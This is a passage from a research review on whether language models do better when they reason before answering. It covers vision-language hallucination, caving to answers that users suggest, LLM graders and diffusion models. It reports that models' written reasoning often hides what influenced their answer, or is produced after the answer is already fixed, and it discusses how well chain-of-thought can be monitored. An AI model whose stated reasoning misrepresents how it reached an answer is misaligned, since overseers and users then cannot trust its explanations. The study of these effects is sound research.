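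Their main measure is the counterfactual hallucination rate. Among images whose true statement the model accepts, this rate is the share for which the model also accepts at least one false statement. The table compares this rate with F1, which combines accuracy on true and false statements. The results for Arabic dialects are averages over Egyptian and Levantine.

| Language | Model | Hallucination rate, answer-first | Hallucination rate, reasoning-first | F1, answer-first | F1, reasoning-first |
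|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| English | Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| English | Fanar-Oryx | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| English | AIN | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Arabic dialects | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Arabic dialects | Gemma-3-27B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Arabic dialects | Fanar-Oryx | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
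| Arabic dialects | AIN | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

Reasoning first lowered Gemma's hallucination rate in every language, although Mousi and colleagues write that it "consistently" increases hallucination. Fanar's rate rose greatly in the dialects, partly because it answered "true" more readily. When it reasoned first, it accepted 76% of the true statements, up from 59%, but also more of the false ones, and its F1 rose slightly. Only AIN, a model specialized in Arabic, became clearly less accurate overall.

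In one case, Qwen3-VL correctly judged a statement true when it answered first, but false when it reasoned first. The statement was that star anise is commonly used in Middle Eastern cuisine and is visible in an image of a chicken biryani. In its reasoning, the model identified the star anise but classed the spice as more typical of South and East Asian cooking. The researchers see this as reasoning that overrides what is visible in the image. However, the statement also makes a claim about Middle Eastern cuisine, so that was part of what the model had been asked to check.

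Asking for an explanation after the answer also had an effect. In the dialects, AIN's hallucination rate was 0.79 when it gave only a verdict and 0.43 when it had to justify the verdict afterwards. Mousi and colleagues suggest that justifying an answer keeps a model closer to the image, but the justification came after the verdict, so the request for one must have caused the drop. Across all the models and languages, the request never raised accuracy on true statements and never lowered it on false ones, which suggests that it mainly made models more likely to answer "false".

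### Resisting a suggested wrong answer

Models often adopt a wrong answer when a user suggests it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, call this caving. They added "I think the answer is X" to multiple-choice questions, where X was a wrong option, and measured how often a model abandoned the correct answer it gave without the suggestion.

For Tulu-3-8B, they compared answering directly with reasoning first. They worded the suggestion the same way in both cases and used only questions that the model got right both ways without it. They changed how the model answered rather than any exemplars. The table covers two consecutive training stages. The first, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of better and worse replies, and the second uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

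| Questions | Training stage | Caving, direct answer | Caving, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Preference optimization | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Arithmetic | Reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Knowledge | Preference optimization | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Knowledge | Reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.65 |

In arithmetic, a model that reasons can check the suggestion by calculating the answer again from the question. On a knowledge question there may be nothing to calculate, and the model can just as easily argue for the suggested option. Its reasoning also gives a reader little warning that the suggestion affected the answer. Gupta and colleagues searched 109 replies in which Tulu-3 or OLMo-2 models had reasoned about a knowledge question and still adopted the suggestion, and found none that mentioned it.

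The test had no condition with an explanation after the answer, so the reductions combine the generation effect with any effect of asking for an explanation.

### Driving and robot control

Models that control vehicles and robots often describe the scene and reason about it before choosing an action. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares this order, called think-then-act, with decide-then-explain. The order was set mainly by fine-tuning models on the same annotated reasoning, placed either before or after the decision. In the navigation task, a car in an underground car park must use signs and floor markings to choose a direction. In the path task, the model predicts points along a route, and the error is their average distance from the correct points.

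| Training data | Order when tested | Navigation F1 (%) | Path error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Decision only | 73.49 | 1.82 |
| Reasoning first | Reasoning-first | 72.14 | 1.83 |
| Decision first | Answer-first | 74.50 | 1.80 |
| Half of each | Reasoning-first | 71.71 | 1.87 |
| Half of each | Answer-first | 74.04 | 1.83 |

The model trained on both orders gives the cleanest comparison, because its weights are the same in the last two rows and only the prompt changes. Its generation effect on navigation is −2.3 points. This difference is small but unlikely to be noise, since the standard deviation for F1 is only 0.10. Training on explanations after the decision gave a better result than training on decisions alone (74.50 against 73.49), probably because the explanations improved the model's weights.

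When the model reasoned first, its decision depended heavily on the text it had written. Lin and colleagues replaced its reasoning with a fixed passage concluding "turn right", and F1 fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. In another test, they kept the model's own reasoning but swapped directions such as left and right, and F1 fell to 16.80%. They argue that the second test rules out simple copying of words, but the swap also changed the stated conclusion, so a model that just copied the last direction would also have failed.

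Reasoning before deciding raised navigation F1 from 63.73% to 68.89% in an earlier version of the model that had little training on driving. As the underlying model improved, direct decisions gained almost ten points and reasoning-first decisions about three, so direct decisions scored higher. Better-written reasoning made up the difference, raising the reasoning-first score to 73.85%, which was still below the best answer-first score.

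Deciding first also gave better results on other tasks. On 90 simulated robot tasks, a model fine-tuned to decide first succeeded 69.2% of the time, compared with 67.1% for one trained to reason first and 62.0% for one trained without reasoning. Each task had ten trials, so the two orders differed by about 19 successes out of 900. Lin and colleagues also told two video models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Video-R1, which order to use, without fine-tuning them. Reasoning first lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.1 points.

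Answering first lets a system in a car act sooner, whatever the effect on accuracy, because a navigation decision takes 3 tokens and the reasoning averages 130.

### Models as graders

Developers also use language models to grade other models' replies, often prompting them to give reasons before a score. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), for example, prompts the model for an explanation and then a verdict on which of two replies is better. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) states that explanations make grades more accurate and closer to human judgement.

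Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether a critique should come before the verdict. Their graders judged whether answers to medical and scientific questions met specific criteria. Depending on the prompt template, the graders were to give a critique and then a verdict, a verdict and then a critique, or a verdict alone.

Writing the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, measured by agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models rather than with human experts. It also made graders more likely to decide that a criterion was met, so they recognized more good answers but missed more bad ones. In seven of the eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more consistently than critiques written before it. As on Ye and Durrett's synthetic task, greater consistency doesn't mean that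 the verdicts were better.

The researchers then used the verdicts as rewards to train small models, and scored those models with a separate grader. Verdict-first grading produced the best or joint best model in 12 of 16 comparisons. With the weaker grader, Qwen2.5-3B, putting the verdict before the critique instead of after it raised the trained models' scores by an average of 1.8 points across eight comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B, the average difference was less than 0.1 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader may write an inaccurate critique and then base its verdict on it. GPT-OSS-20B is also trained to reason before its visible reply, which could make the order of the visible parts less important.

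### Which tasks gain from reasoning first

The generation effect is largest when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model can work out reliably in writing but not in a single pass, as in joining the last letters of words, tracking coin flips and solving multi-step arithmetic. The effect also appears in models newer than those of 2022. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 loses accuracy when a prompt asks for the answer first.

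Much of the variation comes from the difference between d, the probability that a model is correct when it answers first, and q, the probability that its written reasoning reaches the right conclusion. If the final answer always follows the reasoning, the generation effect is q − d. On last letters, d was zero for LaMDA and q was high. In the driving experiments, d rose faster than q as the model improved, so reasoning went from helping to hurting. For a weak grader, q may be low because its critiques are often wrong.

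Effects near zero are common when the model can already answer directly or when writing adds little information. The TruthfulQA results mostly fit this pattern, as do the results on image statements for Qwen3-VL and Gemma. Negative effects appear on tasks where the model has to judge what it sees or apply a loosely defined standard. A written description of a car park, for example, leaves out most of the image, and each extra sentence is another chance to misstate the scene or change the criterion. InstructGPT's large drop on e-SNLI may have a similar cause.

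Reasoning first doesn't always help on tasks that need several steps. On LogiQA, a test of deduction, three of Xie's four models did no better when they reasoned first. Both video models did worse with reasoning first on one of the video benchmarks, which asks models to count objects and estimate distances. In those tasks, the written steps may be no more reliable than the direct answer, whereas in arithmetic each step is usually easier than the whole problem.

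## Models that reason unasked or before the visible reply

The 2022 comparison requires a condition in which the model answers before writing any reasoning. Exemplars without reasoning seem to have been enough to get this from LaMDA, which solved few GSM8K problems that way. Newer models have learned in training to work through problems, and many do so even when told not to. Others reason in a separate pass before the visible reply. In both cases, researchers can count an answer as direct when it actually followed written reasoning.

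### Requested and forced direct answers

A researcher can ask a model for a direct answer, or force one by writing the start of the answer and stopping the model after a few words. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, using 29 models with downloadable weights and up to 35 billion parameters. They switched off any built-in reasoning mode and used no exemplars in the main test.

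In the requested-answer condition, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. In the forced-answer condition, the researchers began the model's reply with the opening of an answer box and allowed at most 16 more tokens. A third condition added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The researchers ran each condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates.

The correct answer to one question about dividing 10 by 2/3 was 3/2. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was asked for only the answer, but it wrote 84 tokens, starting with the rule that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. When the researchers began the answer for it, the model wrote 10 × 3/2, which was wrong.

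The table shows how often requested answers ran past 16 tokens and how many of those long answers contained a reasoning step, which a language model judged from a sample. At most 1% of short answers contained a reasoning step.

| Benchmark | Long requested answers | Long answers with a reasoning step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 63% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 43% | 68% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 32% | 44% |

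On GSM8K, roughly 27% of all requested answers contained reasoning that the prompt had ruled out. The share of long answers ranged from 0% to 100% across models, and model size doesn't predict it well. In a repeat of the experiment with six larger models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote long answers to 41% of GSM8K questions, while the largest Mistral model, with 675 billion parameters, wrote none.

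The wording of the request also mattered. Nearly every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt gave no instruction about working, and a third were long even when it said not to show any working "under any circumstances". Forced accuracy varied little across six different requests (22.8% to 25.1%), but requested accuracy rose in every model for which a new wording clearly increased the share of long answers.

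### How unrequested reasoning hides a gain

Let C be a model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning, F its accuracy when forced to answer directly, and w the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as step-by-step ones and short answers are as accurate as forced ones, requested accuracy is R = wC + (1 − w)F. The measured gain from reasoning is then

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

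If unrequested reasoning helps as much as requested reasoning, a model that reasons in half of its supposedly direct answers would show only half the gain. That assumption is only roughly true. On MATH-500, long replies to requests for a direct answer were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for step-by-step answers and 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions.

The formula still works well for Qwen4-Max, a commercial Alibaba model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. It was the most accurate model in the study on both mathematics benchmarks. The MATH-500 row covers 398 questions and the other rows 100 each. Gains are in percentage points.

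| Benchmark | Long requested answers | Gain over forced answers | Gain predicted by the formula | Gain over requested answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 79% | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |

Qwen4-Max gained only 2.7 points because it had already reasoned in most of the answers used for comparison. The small gain therefore does not show that the model no longer needs written reasoning for competition mathematics.

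The choice of baseline also changed which model appeared to gain more from reasoning in about one in five pairs. On MATH-500, larger models gained more in seven of eight model series when the baseline answers were requested, but in only four when they were forced.

Forced answers also have problems. One Qwen3.6 model wrote at length in only 4% of its requested MATH-500 answers, yet its accuracy rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers wrote the beginning of its answer. The opening itself must have helped. On HotpotQA, where many answers are long names, length was a poor sign of reasoning and the correction by 1 − w didn't help.

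### What this does to the exemplar and generation effects

Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its direct answers. One of the 16 was the 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, which gave LaMDA answer-only exemplars but did not otherwise restrict its output. Such exemplars are a fairly good restraint, however. When Ariel and colleagues put five of them before the request on GSM8K, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

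Compared with no exemplars, the same five exemplars lowered accuracy by 5.67 points when the models were asked for a direct answer and raised it by 2.87 points when the answer was forced. The gain with forced answers seems to show that the exemplars helped a little with the task itself. When a direct answer was only requested, they also stopped much of the reasoning that the models would otherwise have written, which lowered accuracy by more than the exemplars' help raised it.

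A researcher studying explanations could easily make this mistake by comparing a prompt that has no exemplars and asks only for the answer with one whose exemplars give the answer and then explain it. The exemplars may stop the model from reasoning first, which would make the explanations seem harmful. Using exemplars in both conditions, as Wei and colleagues and Ye and Durrett did, removes most of this problem.

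Some of it could remain, because answer-first exemplars contain reasoning and may encourage a model to start by reasoning. In a hypothetical case, the model reasons before 4% of its answers after answer-only exemplars and before 14% after answer-first ones, and reasoning raises accuracy by 50 points. That 10-point difference alone would add 5 points to the exemplar effect, more than most of the effects in the 2022 experiments.

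The measured generation effect shrinks in the same way as the gain in the formula. If the model reasons first in 40% of its answer-first replies, a true effect of 20 points would appear as 12.

### Whether reasoning exemplars still raise accuracy

If strong models reason without being shown how, worked exemplars may teach them little. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this on GSM8K and MATH with Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and other open-weight models. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and only the exemplars varied.

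On GSM8K, the prompt without exemplars scored highest once Cheng and colleagues read its answers from the box. Exemplars had seemed to help at first, when the standard scoring program took the last number in a reply as the answer. Without exemplars, the last number was often not the boxed answer, so the program marked some correct replies wrong. The comparison was uneven because they corrected only the scores without exemplars, but in later tests they corrected the scores for every condition.

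With corrected scoring, eight exemplars usually gave strong models the same accuracy as none, or slightly less. Several methods of choosing exemplars made no real difference, and changing the number of exemplars only occasionally raised accuracy, by around 0.2 points. Weaker and older models, such as Llama 2 7B and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, still improved clearly with exemplars. Solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, worked better as exemplars than the traditional ones but rarely better than no exemplars.

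Two sets of ablations suggest how the exemplars affected accuracy. Under the old scoring, Cheng and colleagues replaced the exemplars' questions with "xxx", then the worked answers too, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage, ending at the level without exemplars. The closing phrase alone had helped, presumably because it led models to end with their answer, where the program looked for it. In the second set, they replaced half the words in the exemplars or shuffled all of them, and accuracy hardly changed in most settings.

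Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the exemplars, citing maps that show low attention to them, but their own error counts suggest otherwise. Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K with eight exemplars as with none, but it missed 92 questions only when it had no exemplars and 91 only when it had them. The exemplars evidently changed what the model wrote, even though the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Small changes to any prompt might do the same.

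Format explains most of a large gain from exemplars in the newer study too. Five answer-only exemplars raised requested accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard by 21.72 points when Ariel and colleagues accepted only answers in the required format, but by 1.42 points when they also accepted correct answers in other formats.

The models in Cheng and colleagues' tests always reasoned before answering, so these results don't measure the exemplar effect as defined earlier. They show that a strong model that reasons anyway gains little on mathematics from reading someone else's reasoning first, though a model that has to answer at once might still gain from it.

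### Reasoning in a separate pass

Reasoning models such as GPT-5 Thinking write a chain of thought before they answer, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes. The user may see a summary of it, or nothing. For the melon problem, the model could first write "3 × 7 = 21, 21 − 10 = 11" where the user can't see it, and then reply, "The answer is 11, because 3 crates of 7 melons are 21 melons, and 21 − 10 = 11."

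The visible reply is answer-first, but the answer came after the reasoning. If h is the reasoning in the separate pass, y the answer and r the visible explanation, the factorization from the start of the report gains a term:

p(h, y, r | x, E) = p(h | x, E) × p(y | x, h, E) × p(r | x, h, y, E)

The answer can depend on everything in h but not on r, although r may repeat steps from h that led to the answer. Moving r before the answer changes little if h has already determined the answer.

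Users can no longer remove h from the leading commercial models. Ariel and colleagues, citing documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, report that the companies' flagship models reason by default and reject requests to switch reasoning off. Users can usually adjust the amount of reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts about five or six effort settings for each size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

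The reasoning is also hard to inspect. *Beyond Training* (2026), which tabulated developers' documentation in May 2026, reports that OpenAI provides summaries and a count of reasoning tokens but not the reasoning itself. Under Anthropic's adaptive setting, the model decides whether and how much to think on each request, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit the thinking from the response by default.

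Advice on exemplars has also changed. In its 2025 report on R1, one of the first widely used reasoning models, DeepSeek says that few-shot prompts consistently made the model perform worse and recommends describing the problem without examples. A few-shot test of whether R1 does better with reasoning before or after the answer would therefore use a prompt format that DeepSeek advises against.

Switching off a model's reasoning, where that is possible, does not guarantee a direct answer. Eight of the smaller models that Ariel and colleagues tested have a switch for reasoning. With it off, they averaged 56.6% on GSM8K when asked for a direct answer and 43.1% when forced to give one.

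### What models can solve without writing

Those forced answers also show how much small models can now do without written reasoning. In 2022, LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems when it answered directly. The eight newer models have at most 35 billion parameters and averaged 43.1% with no exemplars and room for only a few tokens. They also averaged 39.6% on MATH-500. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so training on similar problems may account for some of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of Greenblatt's competition problems, which are harder than GSM8K problems, without written reasoning.

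OpenAI researchers have linked this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For N tokens, it is

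perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. To predict better, the network must work out more within a single pass, and the same skill plausibly helps with direct answers. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a LessWrong post by draganover, also finds a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought.

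OpenAI published perplexity figures for its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

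Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. A looped transformer, for example, sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token, which allows more dependent steps in one pass. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers say the model reasons less in visible text.

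As direct answers improve, the generation effect should shrink even in a perfectly controlled experiment, at least on problems that written reasoning already solves. A small effect in a new model could therefore mean either that the model can solve the problem in one pass or that it reasoned somewhere the experimenter didn't count.

### What a clean test of order would need

The simplest way to avoid unwanted reasoning is to use a model with downloadable weights, turn off any separate reasoning pass and write the start of its answer. This suits the answer-first order because the researcher can stop the model once it has answered without losing anything.

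Forced openings could also add a fourth condition, in which the model sees reasoning-first exemplars but must answer at once. This condition could separate the benefit of writing (W) from any difference between what the exemplars' explanations add after the answers (F) and before them (B), which the three standard formats can't do alone.

| Exemplars | How the model's reply begins | Expected accuracy |
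|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | "The answer is" | A |
| Answer-first | "The answer is" | A + F |
| Reasoning-first | "The answer is" | A + B |
| Reasoning-first | The model's own reasoning, then "The answer is" | A + B + W |

The last two rows have identical exemplars, so the difference between them estimates W, though imperfectly, because forcing an answer after exemplars that all reason first may confuse the model. Inserting the same words before the answer in every row would at least spread any effect of the opening, like the one in the Qwen3.6 model, across all four conditions. The test would also need several sets of exemplars and a scoring rule that accepts correct answers in any format.

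It would be useful to also run the answer-only and answer-first prompts without forced openings and report how often the model reasons before answering in each. This would show how the prompts work in ordinary use.

None of this is possible from outside with a flagship model that always reasons. Even if the interface lets a researcher write the start of the visible reply, the model has already reasoned in a separate pass. If the model decides whether to reason, the researcher could keep only the replies with zero reasoning tokens, but that would probably select easier questions. In the smaller models, Ariel and colleagues found that the odds of a long requested answer rose by 11% for every 10-point increase in a mathematics question's difficulty.

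## Diffusion language models, where the printed order is not the order of generation

When a left-to-right model prints its answer first, it has also generated the answer first, so experiments on such models can't separate the effect of the answer's position from the effect of how much the model had already written when it generated the answer. Masked diffusion language models make it possible to separate these effects because they can fill in the end of a reply before the beginning.

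### How the model fills in a reply

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. In training, the model receives text with a random share of the tokens hidden and learns to predict all the hidden tokens at once. The model has no causal mask, so each prediction can use the visible text on both sides.

To write a reply, LLaDA starts with a fixed number of masked positions. At each step it predicts a token for every masked position, keeps the predictions it gives the highest probability, and masks the others again. Its predictions for the remasked positions can change at the next step, when more text is visible, but it never revises a token it has kept. With 256 positions and 256 steps, it keeps one token per step.

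In an invented run on the melon problem, with the answer printed first and several tokens kept at each stage, the canvas might develop like this (□ is a masked position):

| Stage | Canvas |
|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| Early | Answer: □ Reasoning: 3 × 7 = □ , □ − 10 = □ |
| Later | Answer: □ Reasoning: 3 × 7 = 21 , 21 − 10 = □ |
| End | Answer: 11 Reasoning: 3 × 7 = 21 , 21 − 10 = 11 |

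The model chose the answer last, even though it appears first on the page. If the model were confident of 11 from the start, it would keep 11 and generate a calculation to fit it, even if the prompt had asked for the reasoning first.

In the earlier notation, the model chooses its answer from p(y | x, v), where v is the text visible at that moment. In a diffusion model, v can contain any part of the reasoning, wherever the answer appears in the output.

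Developers often limit this freedom by dividing the output into blocks and generating them from left to right. Nie and colleagues did this for the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA, which otherwise produced far too many end-of-text tokens.

A model can also favour an answer long before it commits to it. In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that, among GSM8K problems LLaDA eventually got right, the correct answer had already appeared as the top guess by halfway through decoding in 24.2% of cases. With the label "Answer:" placed near the end of the canvas, the figure was 75.8%.

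### Asking for the answer first

Yu and colleagues compared the two printed orders in Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, and in two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Dream-7B's developers built it from the weights of a left-to-right model. The prompts used instructions to set the order and contained no exemplars, and the diffusion models had a single block of 256 positions.

Besides GSM8K and MATH-500, the tests used a new benchmark, ReasonOrderQA. Each of its 1,000 problems hides three or four numbers (e.g. "The secret key X is 42") in a long passage of irrelevant sentences. The model must find the numbers and put them into a formula.

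The paper's abstract reports relative drops in accuracy of up to 67% for Qwen and at most 14% for LLaDA when the prompt asks for the answer first. These figures are more likely to be percentage points. On ReasonOrderQA, where the paper prints both scores, the relative drops are 68.0% and 17.0%, above the reported maximums, while the drops in points are 62.4 and 11.7, within them. A chart caption also gives 67 as Qwen's "gain" on GSM8K from reasoning first. Qwen scored about 23% there when it answered first, so a 67-point gain implies a score of about 90% when it reasoned first, and a relative drop of nearly three quarters.

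The paper's conclusion gives yet another figure for LLaDA, a relative drop of at most 4%. That matches only the GSM8K result, where LLaDA lost about 2 points from a score of around 55%. Dream lost 46 points on GSM8K, 11 on MATH-500 and 16 on ReasonOrderQA.

Yu and colleagues also changed the rule that decides which tokens LLaDA keeps. The table shows accuracy on ReasonOrderQA in per cent.

| Model and rule | Reasoning printed first | Answer printed first | Difference (points) | Relative drop |
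|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, largest lead over the second choice | 74.7 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 19.7% |
| LLaDA, highest probability (default) | 69.0 | 57.3 | 11.7 | 17.0% |
| LLaDA, lowest entropy | 60.4 | 54.5 | 5.9 | 9.8% |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1 | 51.1 | 9.0 | 15.0% |
| LLaDA, forced left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8 | 29.4 | 62.4 | 68.0% |

LLaDA's freedom to generate tokens in any order explains only a small part of its contrast with Qwen. Forcing it to generate tokens from left to right increased the accuracy it lost by answering first from 11.7 to 16.8 points, still far below Qwen's 62.4. Qwen had more accuracy to lose because it was much better at these problems when it reasoned first. LLaDA was also better than Qwen at answering early. One possible reason is that its network can compute at the masked positions after the answer and use the results to choose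 the answer, somewhat as newer left-to-right models use filler tokens before an answer.

### When LLaDA fixed its answers

The four levels of ReasonOrderQA use different formulas. The next table gives the average step, out of 256, by which LLaDA had fixed the whole answer in replies with the answer printed first.

| Level | Formula | Step, default rule | Step, forced left to right | Approximate accuracy, default rule |
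|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 10.0 | 99% |
| D2 | X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 10.1 | 55% |
| D3 | (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 11.9 | 35% |
| D4 | (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 13.4 | 1% |

LLaDA's average confidence in its answer tokens fell from about 0.99 on the easiest level to 0.55 on the hardest. Since the default rule keeps confident tokens first, the model fills in easier text, such as the numbers it has found in the passage, before it settles hard answers. Yu and colleagues argue that this delay protects accuracy. The D3 results give some support, because the share of correct guesses for the answer rose from about 25% at step 20 to 35% at the end.

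The hardest level shows that a later answer isn't necessarily a better one. LLaDA solved only one of the 109 problems at that level, and it committed to that answer earlier than its average for the wrong ones. On D3, too, correct answers came early, at about step 30 on average, compared with 63.1 for all answers. The model may commit late on some problems because it can't solve them.

Yu and colleagues describe two conditions that weaken the benefit: an answer that is about as easy to predict as its reasoning, and a long canvas. The first occurred on D2, where accuracy stopped improving after about 20 steps. As for canvas length, LLaDA's guesses included nearly all the hidden numbers within 11 steps at every level with 64 positions, but this took between 20 and 87 steps with 256 positions. Yu and colleagues present the link between confidence and order as an empirical pattern, not a guarantee.

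### Answers fixed before the reasoning printed ahead of them

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, kept the answer at the end of the printed reply and recorded when the model fixed each token. They call a reply "answer-first" if the model fixes the answer before the median token of the reasoning.

On MATH-500 with 512 positions, 73.9% of LLaDA-8B's replies were of this kind. The model typically fixed its answer 23% of the way through generation, while the median reasoning token came at 50%. Much of the displayed reasoning was therefore post-hoc, although a reader would see an ordinary chain of thought.

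Prompting a diffusion language model to reason could make it fix its answer early more often. On 1,069 GSM8K questions, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the share of replies where this happened from 15.9% to 24.5%, and accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.3%.

Yeom and colleagues then restricted LLaDA to filling in tokens within 16 positions of the leftmost mask, a rule they call frontier gating. With the same step-by-step prompt, accuracy rose to 83.2%. With the plainer prompt, frontier gating corrected 59.5% of the errors in which the unrestricted model had generated the answer first, but only 16.4% of its other errors.

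On MATH-500, the gain also depended on canvas length. The table shows how much of the reasoning the unrestricted model wrote after finalizing its answer, and how many accuracy points frontier gating added.

| Model | Reasoning after answer: 256 positions | 512 | 1,024 | Gain from gating: 256 positions | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 80% | 77% | 2% | +9.3 | +8.1 | +0.4 |
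| LLaDA-1.5 | 84% | 80% | 6% | +13.0 | +6.9 | +4.9 |
| Dream-7B | 2% | 2% | 1% | +3.2 | +2.4 | +5.3 |

For the two LLaDA models, the gain from frontier gating shrank as they wrote less after the answer. Dream wrote almost nothing after its answer at any length but still gained a little, so early answers can't be the whole explanation. Frontier gating also changes the order of all the other tokens, and the order within the reasoning may matter too. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion models with free order tended to skip uncertain connectives such as "Therefore" and "Since" and insert them later to fit the surrounding text.

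Ni and colleagues found that free order often matched or beat left-to-right order when a model had one try at each problem. But with 1,024 tries, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the problems in a programming benchmark only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order. The order was free only within blocks of 32 positions, so the model could not generate an answer at the end of a long reply far ahead of the reasoning. This may be why their single-try results don't show the losses that Yeom and colleagues found.

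### Holding back the answer position

To isolate the effect of the answer's timing, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice problems with four options. The canvas had 280 masked positions for reasoning, followed by the label "Final answer:" and one masked position for the letter. In one condition, the model could not fill in the letter until step 140, about halfway through.

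Any such interference might change accuracy, so another condition held back a single reasoning token instead. For each question, the researchers chose a token that the model would normally fix at almost the same time as the answer, and delayed it until the same step. The printed layout was identical in all conditions.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Gain over reasoning delay (points) |
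|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 | +2.5 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 | +2.2 |
| Dream-7B | 55.3 | 55.8 | 69.7 | +13.9 |

All three gains are statistically significant, though the comparison for LLaDA-8B depends on 34 questions. The model got 25 of them right only with the answer delayed and 9 right only with the reasoning token delayed. Delaying the reasoning token disturbed the order of the other tokens more than delaying the answer did, so the control was not too mild.

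Dream's larger gain doesn't show that it is generally more prone to answering too early, because it had more errors to correct and Yeom and colleagues can't explain why its accuracy without a delay was so low. They also acknowledge that the answer may be an unusually influential token, and that delaying an equally influential reasoning token might help too.

The models fixed their answers much earlier with the prepared canvas. LLaDA-8B did so 2% of the way through generation and Dream 0.7%, compared with 23% and 42% on ordinary MATH-500 replies. A labelled blank seems to prompt an immediate answer, which fits the effect of the "Answer:" label in the study by Li and colleagues. The gains may therefore apply only to formats that reserve a place for the answer. The wrong options came from unrelated questions, so they were probably easier to rule out than typical mistakes. Frontier gating gave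 no gain on two programming benchmarks, where the answer is not a short separate span.

### When delay is not enough

Mistakes in the reasoning already on the canvas can also affect a later answer. In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) gave diffusion models the evidence for a HotpotQA question only after 20 of 32 steps, when the models had usually settled on an answer. Four steps later, Liao and Li masked the answer so that the model would generate it again. Accuracy was 55.6% when the old reasoning stayed and 96.7% when it was masked too.

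These were multiple-choice questions. With free-form answers, masking the reasoning as well as the answer added 46 points for LLaDA but only 1 for Dream, which already did well when it could change only the answer. The tests covered three models of similar size, and Liao and Li caution that larger or differently designed diffusion models may behave differently.

### Early or late compared with what

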